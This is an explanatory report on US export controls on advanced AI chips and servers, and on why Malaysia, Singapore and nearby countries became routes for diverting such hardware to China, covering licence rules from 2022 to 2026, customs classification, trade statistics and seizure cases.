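# Why Southeast Asia became a conduit for controlled AI hardware

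## The US controls and the countries they left open

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The controls mainly affect data-centre processors from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, and the servers built around them. Developers use this hardware to train and run large AI models, and the US government wants to keep China from using it for military modernisation and surveillance. Chinese companies have still obtained it. Nobody has a full count, but a large share of the chips known or alleged to have reached China since 2022 went through companies, airports and warehouses in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and their neighbours.

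Southeast Asia became a conduit partly because of how US officials drew the controls. For four years they required a licence for exports to China, and later to some forty other countries, but left most of the rest of the world open, including the region's main trading and electronics centres.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which govern goods with both civilian and military uses. Most goods leave the United States without a licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item, the destination country, the recipient and the intended use.

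### What counts as controlled AI hardware

Controlled AI hardware consists of AI chips that meet the performance thresholds in the US export rules, and servers that contain such chips. The thresholds are based on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 and became the usual yardstick for AI computing power, performs just under 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is a little under 16,000. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more are controlled, as are some weaker chips with high performance for their silicon area. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced TPP in October 2023, after exporters complained that the previous measure counted "operations",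 a word with no consistent meaning in the industry.

A server falls under the controls because of the chips inside it. One commenter on the first rule asked BIS to exempt computers that contain a single controlled chip. BIS refused because sellers could then have avoided the controls by building chips into larger products.

The controls also reach hardware that has never been in the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, and companies in several Asian countries build the servers. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to chips that foreign factories make with certain US technology. The National Law Review (2026) explains that such a chip stays under US rules after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign board or server. A server shipped from Taipei to Shanghai can therefore need permission from the US government.

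### One server, three cities

To illustrate the basic terms of export control, suppose that in 2024 a server maker in California sells a server with eight H100 chips to a trading company in Kuala Lumpur, and the server ends up in Shenzhen, in southern China.

In 2024, exporting controlled AI hardware from California to Kuala Lumpur required no licence if the buyer had no Chinese parent company and the seller neither knew nor had reason to know that the goods would go on to China. The invoice had to show the goods' control number. BIS added that requirement in October 2023 so that foreign companies could recognise controlled hardware, and it makes it harder for the buyer in Kuala Lumpur to claim later that it didn't know the goods were controlled.

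Once the server lands in Kuala Lumpur, the trading company might sell it to another firm in the same city. US rules call that an in-country transfer, and BIS can require a licence for it as well. Or the company might leave the server at the airport and book it onto another plane. That is a transshipment, in which goods are unloaded in a third country and sent on. Transshipment is routine at airports and seaports and is lawful in itself.

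Flying a controlled AI server from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen is a re-export, meaning the shipment of an item subject to US rules from one foreign country to another. This is the step that breaks US law, because the server needs a BIS licence to enter China from any country. In 2024, BIS reviewed applications for these licences with a presumption of denial. The rules apply to the server even if the sender is a Malaysian who has never set foot in the United States.

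The server in the example has now been diverted, meaning that it was sent to a destination or user other than the declared one, in breach of export rules. Who broke the law, and when, depends on what each party knew. If the trading company bought the server in good faith and found a customer in Shenzhen some months later, the first flight was lawful and only the re-export was an offence. If it had the Shenzhen customer from the start, US law treats the first flight as an export to China with a stop in Malaysia, and the company also lied about the end user, the organisation that will operate the hardware.

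Suppose instead that the server stays in Malaysia. The trading company installs it in a data centre, and an engineer in Shenzhen rents it over the internet. This is remote access. No goods cross a border to the Chinese customer, and for years BIS did not treat the service as an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, quotes the agency's earlier advice that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Remote access can serve the same Chinese customers as diversion, which was an offence, but until November 2026 it was an ordinary business on the common reading of the rules.

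### The licence map from 2022 to 2025

Whether the flight to Kuala Lumpur needed a licence depended on the date.

| In force from | Where advanced chips and servers needed a licence | Position of Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | China, and soon afterwards Macau | Open |
| 17 November 2023 | China, Macau and some 40 more countries; also any buyer, anywhere, with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | Open, unless the buyer had such a parent |
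| January 2025 (the "diffusion rule", never enforced) | The whole world, in tiers | In practice as before |
| 19 November 2026 | The 2023 list plus five countries; also data centres anywhere that supply much computing power to Chinese companies | Licence needed, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States |

BIS released the first controls on 7 October 2022. They required a licence for hardware bound for China, which for US export purposes includes Hong Kong, but not for hardware bound for Singapore. The buyer's nationality made no difference, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company could buy chips for use in Singapore without a licence.

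From 17 November 2023, the October 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to any buyer headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, wherever the buyer took delivery. The requirement also covered buyers whose ultimate parent company was headquartered in one of these places. Applications for all such buyers faced a presumption of denial.

The same rule extended the licensing requirement beyond China and Macau to three of the country groups BIS uses: D:1, countries that raise national security concerns; D:4, those that raise missile technology concerns; and D:5, those under an arms embargo. It left out members of these groups that are also on BIS's lists of friendlier countries. A July 2025 Bloomberg story in the Bangkok Post, *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*, put the number of additional countries at more than 40.

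In 2023 BIS wrote that it was widening the list "to address diversion concerns", meaning that chips might be sent on from these places to China and Macau. But it reused three country groups drawn up for other reasons, so membership had little to do with how likely a country was to be used for diversion. Vietnam and Laos were in the national security group. Cambodia and Myanmar were also under a US arms embargo at the time. Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were in the missile group. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia were in none of the three, so from November 2023 a server needed a licence to go to Laos but not to Singapore.

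For most of the added countries, those outside the embargoed group, BIS reviewed licence applications with a presumption of approval, as long as the buyer had no parent in an embargoed country. Much of the requirement's value came from the record it created. An official saw the buyer's name and declared use before the goods left, and could ask questions. According to Bloomberg, Biden officials meant the measure to counter smuggling and give them a better view of key markets.

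In the four open Southeast Asian countries, whether a sale needed a licence depended on who ultimately owned the buyer. The seller had to determine this itself, largely from what the buyer told it. A company with Malaysian or Singaporean owners on paper could therefore order hundreds of servers without a licensing officer reviewing the order.

The legal extent of the opening is disputed. In November 2026 BIS stated that the 2023 requirement had always covered purchases on behalf of Chinese companies as well as deliveries to them. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the 2023 text requires a licence for shipments "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, and that BIS reads those words to include cases where the Chinese company was the indirect purchaser or the remote user of more than half of a data centre's computing power. On this view, companies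 that had read the text more narrowly should report themselves. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from another law firm, Morrison Foerster, calls the agency's assertions about past data-centre arrangements "contestable". If BIS is right, some deals that the trade regarded as lawful were unlawful. In practice this changes little, because a seller that did not know of a hidden Chinese purchaser had no reason to apply for a licence under either reading.

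In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the diffusion rule. It would have extended licence requirements to every country, in tiers, with the closest US allies almost exempt. TechRepublic's *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs* describes the caps for the middle tier, which would have included all four Southeast Asian countries. Buyers without special status could together have imported the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips per country. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could have doubled its allotment, and a company that met certain security conditions could have bought up to 320,000 over two years.

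After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) notes that the agency left the text in the regulations but did not enforce it. According to Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden-Era AI Diffusion Rule*, the agency issued with the announcement a list of warning signs of diversion and steps that companies should take to check their customers.

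The diffusion rule had moved part of the 2023 ownership test into a different section of the regulations. When BIS said that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, some companies wondered whether the old test still applied. Crowell & Moring (2026) report that BIS settled the question only on 31 May 2026, with guidance that a sale to a Chinese-owned subsidiary outside China still needed a licence. For about a year, then, people responsible for applying the one requirement that covered Kuala Lumpur and Singapore were unsure whether it was still in force.

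In July 2025, Bloomberg reported on a draft US rule that would have required licences for chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand, because officials suspected that intermediaries there were passing chips to China. Chip shipments to Malaysia had surged in the preceding months, and Malaysian officials had promised Washington to look closely at imports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in general terms that there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not issue the draft, and its next large change loosened controls. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to export certain less powerful chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exports of the strongest chips to China remained off limits.

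### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a new rule on 15 November 2026 and put it into force four days later. The release came during a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power and that US authorities are investigating over alleged diversion. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an export rule. Since an executive order of autumn 2026, US government documents have used "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence".

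BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Its summary describes the five as "countries which present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and later in the document BIS calls the risk "unacceptable". The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. The requirement also covers transfers inside each country. According to The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, a company in Singapore now needs a US licence before reselling a server, whether the customer is in Singapore or Malaysia.

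The requirement does not apply to buyers that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, provided that the supplier files a monthly report. According to the National Law Review, the report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, the quantity, the computing performance and the date. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its data centres in Malaysia, though BIS now learns what the company has received.

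Until November 2026, a buyer in Kuala Lumpur needed a licence only if somebody established that it had a Chinese parent. Now it needs one unless somebody establishes that it has an American parent. The old rule helped front companies, which buy in their own name while hiding the real buyer, because they needed no licence as long as nobody knew who owned them. A buyer whose owners are unknown now needs a licence.

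BIS reviews applications for the five countries case by case, weighing national security, the strength of the country's own export controls and its cooperation with BIS on enforcement. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), applications for the older groups, the countries on the national security and missile lists, still have a presumption of approval. A Vietnamese company with no Chinese parent therefore starts from a better position than a Singaporean one. BIS's view of the region has changed considerably since 2023, when Vietnam needed a licence and Singapore did not.

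BIS threatens governments as well as companies. It writes that it will watch for "countries that tolerate evasion", and the consequences it lists include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system. This threat gives Malaysia and Singapore a reason to use their own export laws on Washington's behalf.

A separate part of the rule covers remote access worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the hardware is going to a data centre that gives companies with a parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country more than 12 million TPP of computing power, roughly what 760 H100 chips provide. Data centres that already sold such companies large amounts of computing power have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

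Finally, the rule removes the diffusion rule from the books, with the remark that it "has never been enforced". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) accordingly describes the licences for the five countries as a requirement "for the first time". This is true in practice, but on paper all five had been under a worldwide licence requirement since January 2025.

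### Nvidia stops shipping

A week after the rule took effect, deliveries to the region reportedly stopped. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a reprint of a Financial Times story of 26 November 2026, relies on three people with knowledge of the matter. They said that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and that companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build Nvidia's chips into servers, had told their customers. They did not know whether the halt was temporary, and Nvidia declined to comment.

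Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the next day that he could not confirm the halt and that the government was asking local businesses how the rule affected them (The Korea Times, *Singapore 'engaging' with local firms over US chip restrictions*, 2026). On 4 December The Business Times still described the reports about Nvidia as unconfirmed, but said shipments were stalling while companies and their suppliers worked out what the rule required. The stoppage seems to result more from caution than from policy. The rule does not ban deliveries outright, and it gave goods already on their way 30 days to arrive. But suppliers now need licences they never needed before, and nobody in the trade has experience getting them. "There's this new rule but no guidance on execution," an executive at a cloud provider told the Financial Times.

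Nvidia has a lot to lose from a long halt. Its Singapore subsidiary booked 104 billion US dollars of revenue in 2025, 72 per cent more than in 2024. That figure is a poor measure of what the region received, because it includes some of Nvidia's Taiwanese and Chinese sales.

The new rule showed how little Malaysia had recorded about its chip imports. Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, told parliament on 1 December that his government had asked the United States for the names of the companies that import Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. The United States may not have a complete list either. BIS learns the buyer and declared end user from licence applications, and the rules had required hardly any during three years of large deliveries to Malaysia.

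The missing licence requirement made diversion through these four countries cheaper and harder to see, but it cannot explain why the trade settled there, because many other countries were open too. Until November 2026, exporters could send servers without a licence to the Philippines, India, Mexico, Poland, most of Africa and nearly all of South America on the same terms as to Malaysia. BIS now puts Brazil in the same class of risk as Singapore.

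## Electronics assembly and the server trade in the region

Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore shipped computer hardware in bulk long before the US restricted any of it. Factories in the region package chips, mount them on circuit boards and build servers, and parts and finished machines often cross several borders along the way. Few other countries that the US rules left open had such an industry.

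### Chip packaging and server plants

The oldest part of the industry is in Penang, in north-western Malaysia, where Intel opened a plant in 1972. Penang specialises in packaging and testing, which involves cutting a finished silicon wafer into separate chips, mounting each one on a base with electrical contacts, sealing it and checking that it works. Fortune (2024) reports that chip companies were investing heavily in Penang, among them the Austrian light-sensor maker AMS Osram and Chinese makers of chip-making equipment. Penang's exports are still growing faster than those of the rest of the country. According to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Export Import Statistics By State, July 2025* (2025), Penang exported RM11.3 billion (about 2.7 billion US dollars) more in July 2025 than a year earlier. Malaysia's total exports rose by only RM8.9 billion, because several other states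 exported less.

Fifty years of chip packaging have given Malaysia technicians, test laboratories, component distributors and transport companies that are used to handling expensive, fragile electronics. Server makers need all of these. Penang plays little direct part in making AI chips, because TSMC, which manufactures most of Nvidia's data-centre chips, packages them mainly in Taiwan.

To build a server, machines first solder the components to a circuit board, and workers then fit the boards, power supplies and cooling into a metal case called a chassis. For large customers, the plant also mounts the servers in a rack, a cabinet about two metres high, and wires and tests them together. Taiwanese contract manufacturers, which build machines for other companies to use or sell, do most of this work worldwide. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, estimated that Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron,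 Wiwynn, Inventec and Mitac accounted for 79.2 per cent of global server shipments in late 2023 and expected their share to reach 82.6 per cent by early 2025.

These manufacturers used to do much of their assembly in China. As U.S.-China relations worsened, their American customers, mainly the big cloud companies, wanted production moved elsewhere, and much of it went to Southeast Asia.

| Company | Location | Work | Dates |
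|---|---|---|---|
| Wiwynn (Taiwan) | Johor, Malaysia | Rack assembly, circuit boards | Project began December 2021; racks in volume from 2023; boards from 2024 |
| Supermicro (US) | Johor, Malaysia | Servers and racks | Shipping since late 2024 |
| Wistron (Taiwan) | Malaysia | Server assembly, circuit boards | Building around 2023 |
| Quanta (Taiwan) | Thailand | Several production lines | Set up by about 2023 |
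| Inventec (Taiwan) | Thailand | Circuit boards, then servers | Planned for 2024 |
| Foxconn (Taiwan) | Hanoi, Vietnam | Refurbished an existing factory | By about 2023 |

Wiwynn's plant is the best documented of these. It is in Senai Airport City, an industrial park in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The Malaysian Investment Development Authority's *Wiwynn Kickstarts Its Phase II Server Plant In Johor, Malaysia* (2022) describes a rack plant begun during the pandemic and a circuit-board plant that followed within months. In August 2022, the Taipei Times reported a further investment of about 65 million dollars in a new factory there. When the rack plant opened, Wiwynn said it wanted to supply AI servers and advanced cooling from Malaysia. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, reported in *Quanta, Wiwynn, and Major Manufacturers Scale Up to Meet Rising Demand* (2023)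 that Wiwynn planned a liquid-cooled line in Johor in October 2023, while Quanta was planning three AI-server factories in California.

Supermicro's output in Johor is less certain. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* (2025), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, puts the new capacity there at up to 5,000 racks a month. Supermicro has given the same figure for its worldwide capacity, across plants in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Malaysia, so the Johor plant probably makes much less.

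Around 2023, the electronics news site Evertiq published an industry forecast in which the new Southeast Asian locations held 23 per cent of the Taiwanese manufacturers' server capacity in 2023 and nearly half by 2026. The forecast covers all servers, most of which have no AI chips.

Singapore has some factories, but it matters more as the place where multinational companies run their Asian sales and purchasing and where distributors hold stock for the region. An order placed and paid for in Singapore often ships straight from a factory in Taiwan to a third country. In early 2025, Fortune reported that customers billed in Singapore accounted for about 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, while shipments to Singapore accounted for 1 or 2 per cent. A smuggler who uses a Singapore company to buy servers and have them delivered to Malaysia therefore looks much like hundreds of legitimate buyers.

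### What a diverter can use

The region's large trade in similar goods may be its most useful feature for somebody who wants to send AI servers to China through a third country. VietnamPlus, the website of Vietnam's state news agency, reports in *Vietnam-Malaysia trade surges 43.4% in eight months* (2026) that computers, electronics and components made up 37.2 per cent of Vietnam's imports from Malaysia between January and August 2026, and 29.2 per cent of its exports to Malaysia. Trade in these goods between the two countries was worth about 5.3 billion dollars over the period, or some 22 million a day, and Vietnam's exports of them to Malaysia had grown by 151 per cent in a year. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers worth about 12 million dollars, which is roughly half a day's trade in these goods on this one route.

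Smugglers of other goods have also used computer parts as cover. Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026) reports that in June 2026 officers found 4,760 vape cartridges, suspected of containing methamphetamine, inside computer casings in a consignment declared as computer spare parts. The smugglers evidently expected such goods to attract little attention.

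The industry also offers services that a diverter would otherwise have to set up alone. Repair shops and integrators (companies that assemble servers to a customer's order) open machines, swap parts and repack the machines every day, and they keep spare chassis, cartons and labels. Warehouses in the region store servers for weeks between the factory and the data centre.

In the case against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro who has pleaded not guilty, US prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers and passed them on to China. According to the journalist Skye Jacobs's summary of the allegations in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, intermediaries relabelled the servers and moved them in unmarked boxes, and the group filled warehouse space with thousands of dummy servers to conceal what had happened to the real ones. Making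 and storing that many dummies would take a large supply of cases and cartons, warehouse space, and people who know what the real product looks like, all of which are routine orders in an electronics district.

Product expertise is harder to attribute to the region. Prosecutors charged Liaw together with a Supermicro employee and an outside contractor, so the expertise in that case allegedly came from inside an American server maker. The charges do not involve the factories. Jacobs's *Taiwan is cracking down on AI chip smuggling* reports that authorities in several investigations have focused on routes and paperwork and have not accused Nvidia or Supermicro of wrongdoing.

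### One tariff heading for laptops and AI servers

Customs officers see most consignments only as a few lines on a declaration. The exporter gives a description, a value, a weight, the sender and recipient, and a tariff code from the Harmonized System, an international classification of goods. The first four digits of the code are the heading, and the next two are the subheading. These six digits are the same in nearly every country, and national authorities can add more.

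Heading 8471 covers computers, including laptops, tablets, desktops, storage units and servers, from basic office servers to those with eight of Nvidia's best chips. Heading 8473 covers parts and accessories for office machines, including computers, so it groups accelerator cards (circuit boards that carry AI chips) with computer cases and memory modules. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* explains that Nvidia places its AI servers under 8471.50 and its cards under 8473.30. These subheadings are narrower, but 8471.50 still includes ordinary servers, and 8473.30 includes nearly every other computer part.

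Customs codes cannot separate controlled chips from others because they classify goods by type and function, while export controls depend on how fast a chip is. No subheading corresponds to a total processing performance of 4,800. Governments have also had little financial reason to create one. Under a 1996 agreement, the main trading countries charge no import duty on computers or their parts, so a wrong code within this group usually costs the treasury nothing.

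A Malaysian officer who has only a customs declaration sees the tariff code and whatever the declarant wrote next to it, but not the US control number on the seller's invoice.

Opening the box helps only if the officer knows what to look for. An AI server is a metal case with fans and connectors, and somebody has to identify the model, establish which chips are inside and compare them with the US thresholds. A high declared value relative to weight could be a clue, since a very expensive server weighs little more than a cheap one, but the declarant also supplies the value.

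Two Malaysian seizures show how people have exploited this. On 5 June 2026, officers found 72 AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, worth an estimated RM52.9 million, in a consignment declared as "computer components". On 15 October, they found the 30 servers mentioned above. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that these were declared as electric components, and that customs officials suspected one syndicate of both attempts and three others. Officials said the goods in both cases were only passing through on their way to another Asian country.

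The senders could have written "servers" and used the correct tariff code, but by then doing so could have led to questions. On 14 July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export US-origin AI chips or send them through the country, with 30 days' notice to the trade ministry. According to Malay Mail, the notice requirement applies to anyone who knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips may go to a restricted use. When it introduced the rule, the ministry was still considering whether to add the chips to its list of strategic goods. Officers therefore had to judge what the sender knew, which is harder than checking an item against a list.

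### What Taiwan's exports to Malaysia show

The best-known evidence that Malaysia became a conduit comes from trade data under these tariff codes. According to Taiwan's International Trade Administration, Taiwan exported $3.4 million of computers to Malaysia in March 2023, $402 million in March 2024 and $1.874 billion in March 2025. Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies AI computing power, drew attention to the figures in April 2025. Tom's Hardware notes that exports jumped in December 2023, just after the US tightened its controls.

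Laptops cannot explain an increase of that size. At 700 dollars each, 1,874 million dollars would buy about 2.7 million laptops in one month, for a country of some 35 million people. At about 407,000 dollars each, the average value of the servers that customs seized in October 2026, it would buy around 4,600 servers. The shipments were surely a mixture, but much of the value must have been in expensive data-centre equipment.

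It is unclear which goods the series counts. Tom's Hardware presents it as all of heading 8471 and warns that it includes cheap notebooks. Heim's post refers to a narrower code, 84718, which covers certain computer units but not laptops. The narrower code is more likely, because the series starts at 3.4 million dollars, which would be very little for all the computers that Taiwan sold to Malaysia in a month. If so, the rise is better evidence of AI hardware than the warning suggests.

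The dollar amounts are a safer guide than the percentages in the headlines, which depend heavily on the starting point. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025) uses a slightly different count of the same Taiwanese agency's data, made by an analyst who posts on X as @kakashiii111. It puts March 2025 at 1.96 billion dollars, close to the other figure, but gives growth since March 2023 as 3,400 per cent, which implies a starting value of about 56 million dollars. Exports grew about 35-fold in two years by this count, compared with about 550-fold by the first.

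By the analyst's count, Malaysia received 1.12 billion dollars' worth of hardware in January 2025, 627 million in February, 1.96 billion in March and a record 2.74 billion in April. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) adds that the four-month total of 6.45 billion exceeded the 4.88 billion for all of 2024. The goods that reached Malaysia from February to April, roughly Nvidia's financial quarter, were worth about an eighth of the revenue Nvidia had projected. Not all of the goods were Nvidia's, but most probably were.

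Exports of computer parts grew far less. Taiwan sent Malaysia $61 million of parts under heading 8473 in March 2025, up from $15 million a year earlier. If Malaysian plants had been buying large numbers of separate accelerator cards to build into servers, this figure should have been much larger. This does not rule out local assembly, because Nvidia also uses 8471.50 for HGX, a board with several AI chips that server makers build into their own machines.

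None of these figures show where the hardware ended up. A server adds the same amount to Taiwan's exports whether it went into a Johor data centre or left for Shenzhen two days later. Heim suggested that buyers were stocking up before the diffusion rule's deadline of 15 May 2025, or that companies were processing the goods in Malaysia and sending them elsewhere. Data centres under construction in Johor also needed servers, and many of their customers were Chinese companies renting computing power.

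Malaysia's statistics do not settle the question. The Department of Statistics Malaysia reported that in March 2025, when Taiwan recorded the leap in computer exports, imports from Taiwan were RM1.7 billion lower than a year earlier. In April they were RM6.8 billion higher, and imports from the United States were up by RM9.7 billion. Part of the mismatch may be timing, since goods that leave Taipei in the last days of March arrive in April. Statistical offices may also credit a server to the country where it was made rather than the one it was shipped from. And some goods may have landed in a free zone, where companies can store and send on goods without importing them for customs purposes, and left without entering Malaysia's import figures. That last explanation is as consistent with lawful transshipment as with diversion.

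More recent figures show an electronics boom across the region. In November 2025, Malaysia imported RM17.5 billion more electrical and electronic goods than a year earlier, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia, but its total imports from Taiwan rose by only RM1.3 billion. The spring surge from Taiwan had either eased or moved to other routes. Taiwan's exports to the countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) reached 23.6 billion dollars in January and February 2026, up 47.5 per cent, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's February exports rise for 28th straight month, hit new high* (2026). That was only slightly faster than the 44.5 per cent growth in Taiwan's exports worldwide, and well below the 83 per cent growth in its exports to the United States.

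In October 2026, the last full month before the new US licence rule, Malaysia's exports rose 61.1 per cent on the year. RTTNews' *Malaysia Trade Surplus Grows Sharply In October* (2026) reports that exports of electrical and electronic goods grew by 87.2 per cent and total imports by 54.4 per cent. Re-exports, which are imported goods sent on without much processing, rose 63.6 per cent, only slightly faster than the 60.3 per cent rise in domestic exports, which suggests that goods passing through did not drive the boom. A Russian-language summary of Bloomberg's report, The Insider's *Экспорт Малайзии вырос на 61% и достиг рекордного уровня* (2026), puts total exports at a record RM239.2 billion, or 58 billion dollars, and reports that sales to the United States rose 107.8 per cent and sales to China 34.8 per cent.

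These figures suggest that lawful demand, much of it American, accounts for most of the growth. Diversion could be worth billions of dollars a year and still be a small part of exports on this scale, so the figures are a poor guide to how much occurs. Smugglers also misdescribe their goods and sometimes their destinations, so the official figure for China would leave out some of what they send.

### Servers built elsewhere

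The hardware in the best-documented diversion cases was made outside Southeast Asia. Officials said the servers seized in October 2026 had come to Malaysia from another Asian country. In the Liaw case, prosecutors describe a route from the United States to Taiwan, then through Southeast Asia to China. In a separate Taiwanese case, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung accuse three people of falsely declaring the destination of some 50 Supermicro servers. If Taiwan and the United States build most AI servers, the factories in Johor, Thailand and Hanoi may have little to do with diversion.

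The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, used serial numbers to trace a rack found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia. The rack held 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Gigabyte had delivered it as a sample in late 2025 and sent smaller orders afterwards. The company said that it had obtained every permit it needed and that the customer had agreed not to resell to restricted destinations. It has asked the customer for an explanation. In this case Malaysia provided the buyer, and no Malaysian factory needed to handle the rack.

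The big plants also sell to customers who would notice missing machines. Wiwynn builds its Johor racks for operators of very large data centres, which order directly and install the equipment themselves, so few of those servers reach a trading company. Taiwanese manufacturers have also built large server plants in Mexico, which was just as open under the US rules, but Mexico's server trade goes to the United States rather than towards China. DIGITIMES describes the business as assembling Asian parts for US delivery.

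Local assembly probably supplied few of the servers that reached China. The trade that grew up around it mattered more, with its distributors, warehouses, freight companies and large volumes of similar cargo. Singapore had all of these with relatively little server assembly of its own, and Malaysia had them before Supermicro shipped its first rack from Johor.

Most of the goods start in Taiwan, which could check them there. Taiwan does not yet treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, so the Keelung prosecutors are relying on forgery law. In October 2026, the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its list of controlled goods. Sending restricted hardware to China would then be a criminal offence, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. Taiwanese customs officers would also have a control-list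 entry to check, which a tariff code doesn't provide. The change would help less in a case like Gigabyte's, where the company says the rack left Taiwan with its permits in order, for a real customer in Malaysia.

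## How an AI server is sold, and where the seller loses sight of it

Gigabyte learned only from press reports, about a year after the sale, that a rack it had sold to a customer in Malaysia might be in Shanghai. Sellers of AI hardware rarely track a machine after delivery. Several companies can buy and resell a server between Nvidia and the organisation that runs it, and each seller mainly checks the company that pays it.

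### From Nvidia to the customer

Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies make them. TSMC makes and packages the H100 in Taiwan, then a contract manufacturer mounts it on a module, a small circuit board that also carries power components. Eight modules go onto a larger board, the HGX. Server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Gigabyte buy these boards and add ordinary processors, memory, network cards and cooling. In the newer Blackwell generation, they also sell whole racks in which 72 chips work as one computer. Some of Nvidia's chips instead go onto accelerator cards that fit into ordinary servers.

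Large cloud companies buy directly from the server maker. Smaller customers usually buy from a reseller. The reseller gets the machine from a distributor, a wholesaler that holds stock and gives credit to resellers in its region. Each sale has its own contract and invoice. A distributor in Singapore may know its reseller in Kuala Lumpur well, but it knows the reseller's customer only as a name on a form, if at all. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* describes Nvidia, which then expected to sell more than six million AI chips in a year, as "several steps removed from the end user".

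Server makers give Nvidia the name of every customer they have checked, and Nvidia decides whether to approve the buyer and whose order comes first, according to an unnamed server maker in *伺服器遭轉賣上海？*, a report on 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's United Daily News. Some of Nvidia's reasons are commercial. The server maker said that when the big cloud companies began designing their own chips, Nvidia gave priority to GPU cloud companies, which buy AI servers and rent out the computing power. Many of these companies are young, so a seller has less history to check.

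### Which sales routes diverters have used

A buyer can get controlled AI hardware in four ways: cards through resellers, servers through resellers, servers directly from a server maker, or servers directly from Nvidia. Diverters have bought through resellers and, prosecutors allege, from server makers. There is less evidence about Nvidia's direct sales.

Cards are small enough for hand luggage. Semafor reported in 2024 that more than 70 distributors were openly advertising what they said were Nvidia products to Chinese buyers, who could usually get them within weeks. It cited the Wall Street Journal's account of a Chinese student who earned $600 for carrying six Nvidia chips through Singapore customs. Such quantities could supply a start-up or a small research institute but not a large technology company.

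Chinese buyers soon got whole servers as well. According to Epoch AI, a research group, an American think tank judged in late 2023 that the volume of smuggled chips was relatively low but expected larger operations, and press investigations in 2024 found widespread smuggling. One of these, *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* by the journalist Qianer Liu, described an appliance company in eastern China that ordered 300 servers, each with eight H100 chips, for 120 million dollars. The company placed the order with a broker in Malaysia rather than one of Nvidia's authorised distributors. That is 400,000 dollars a server, close to the average value of the servers that Malaysian customs seized in October 2026.

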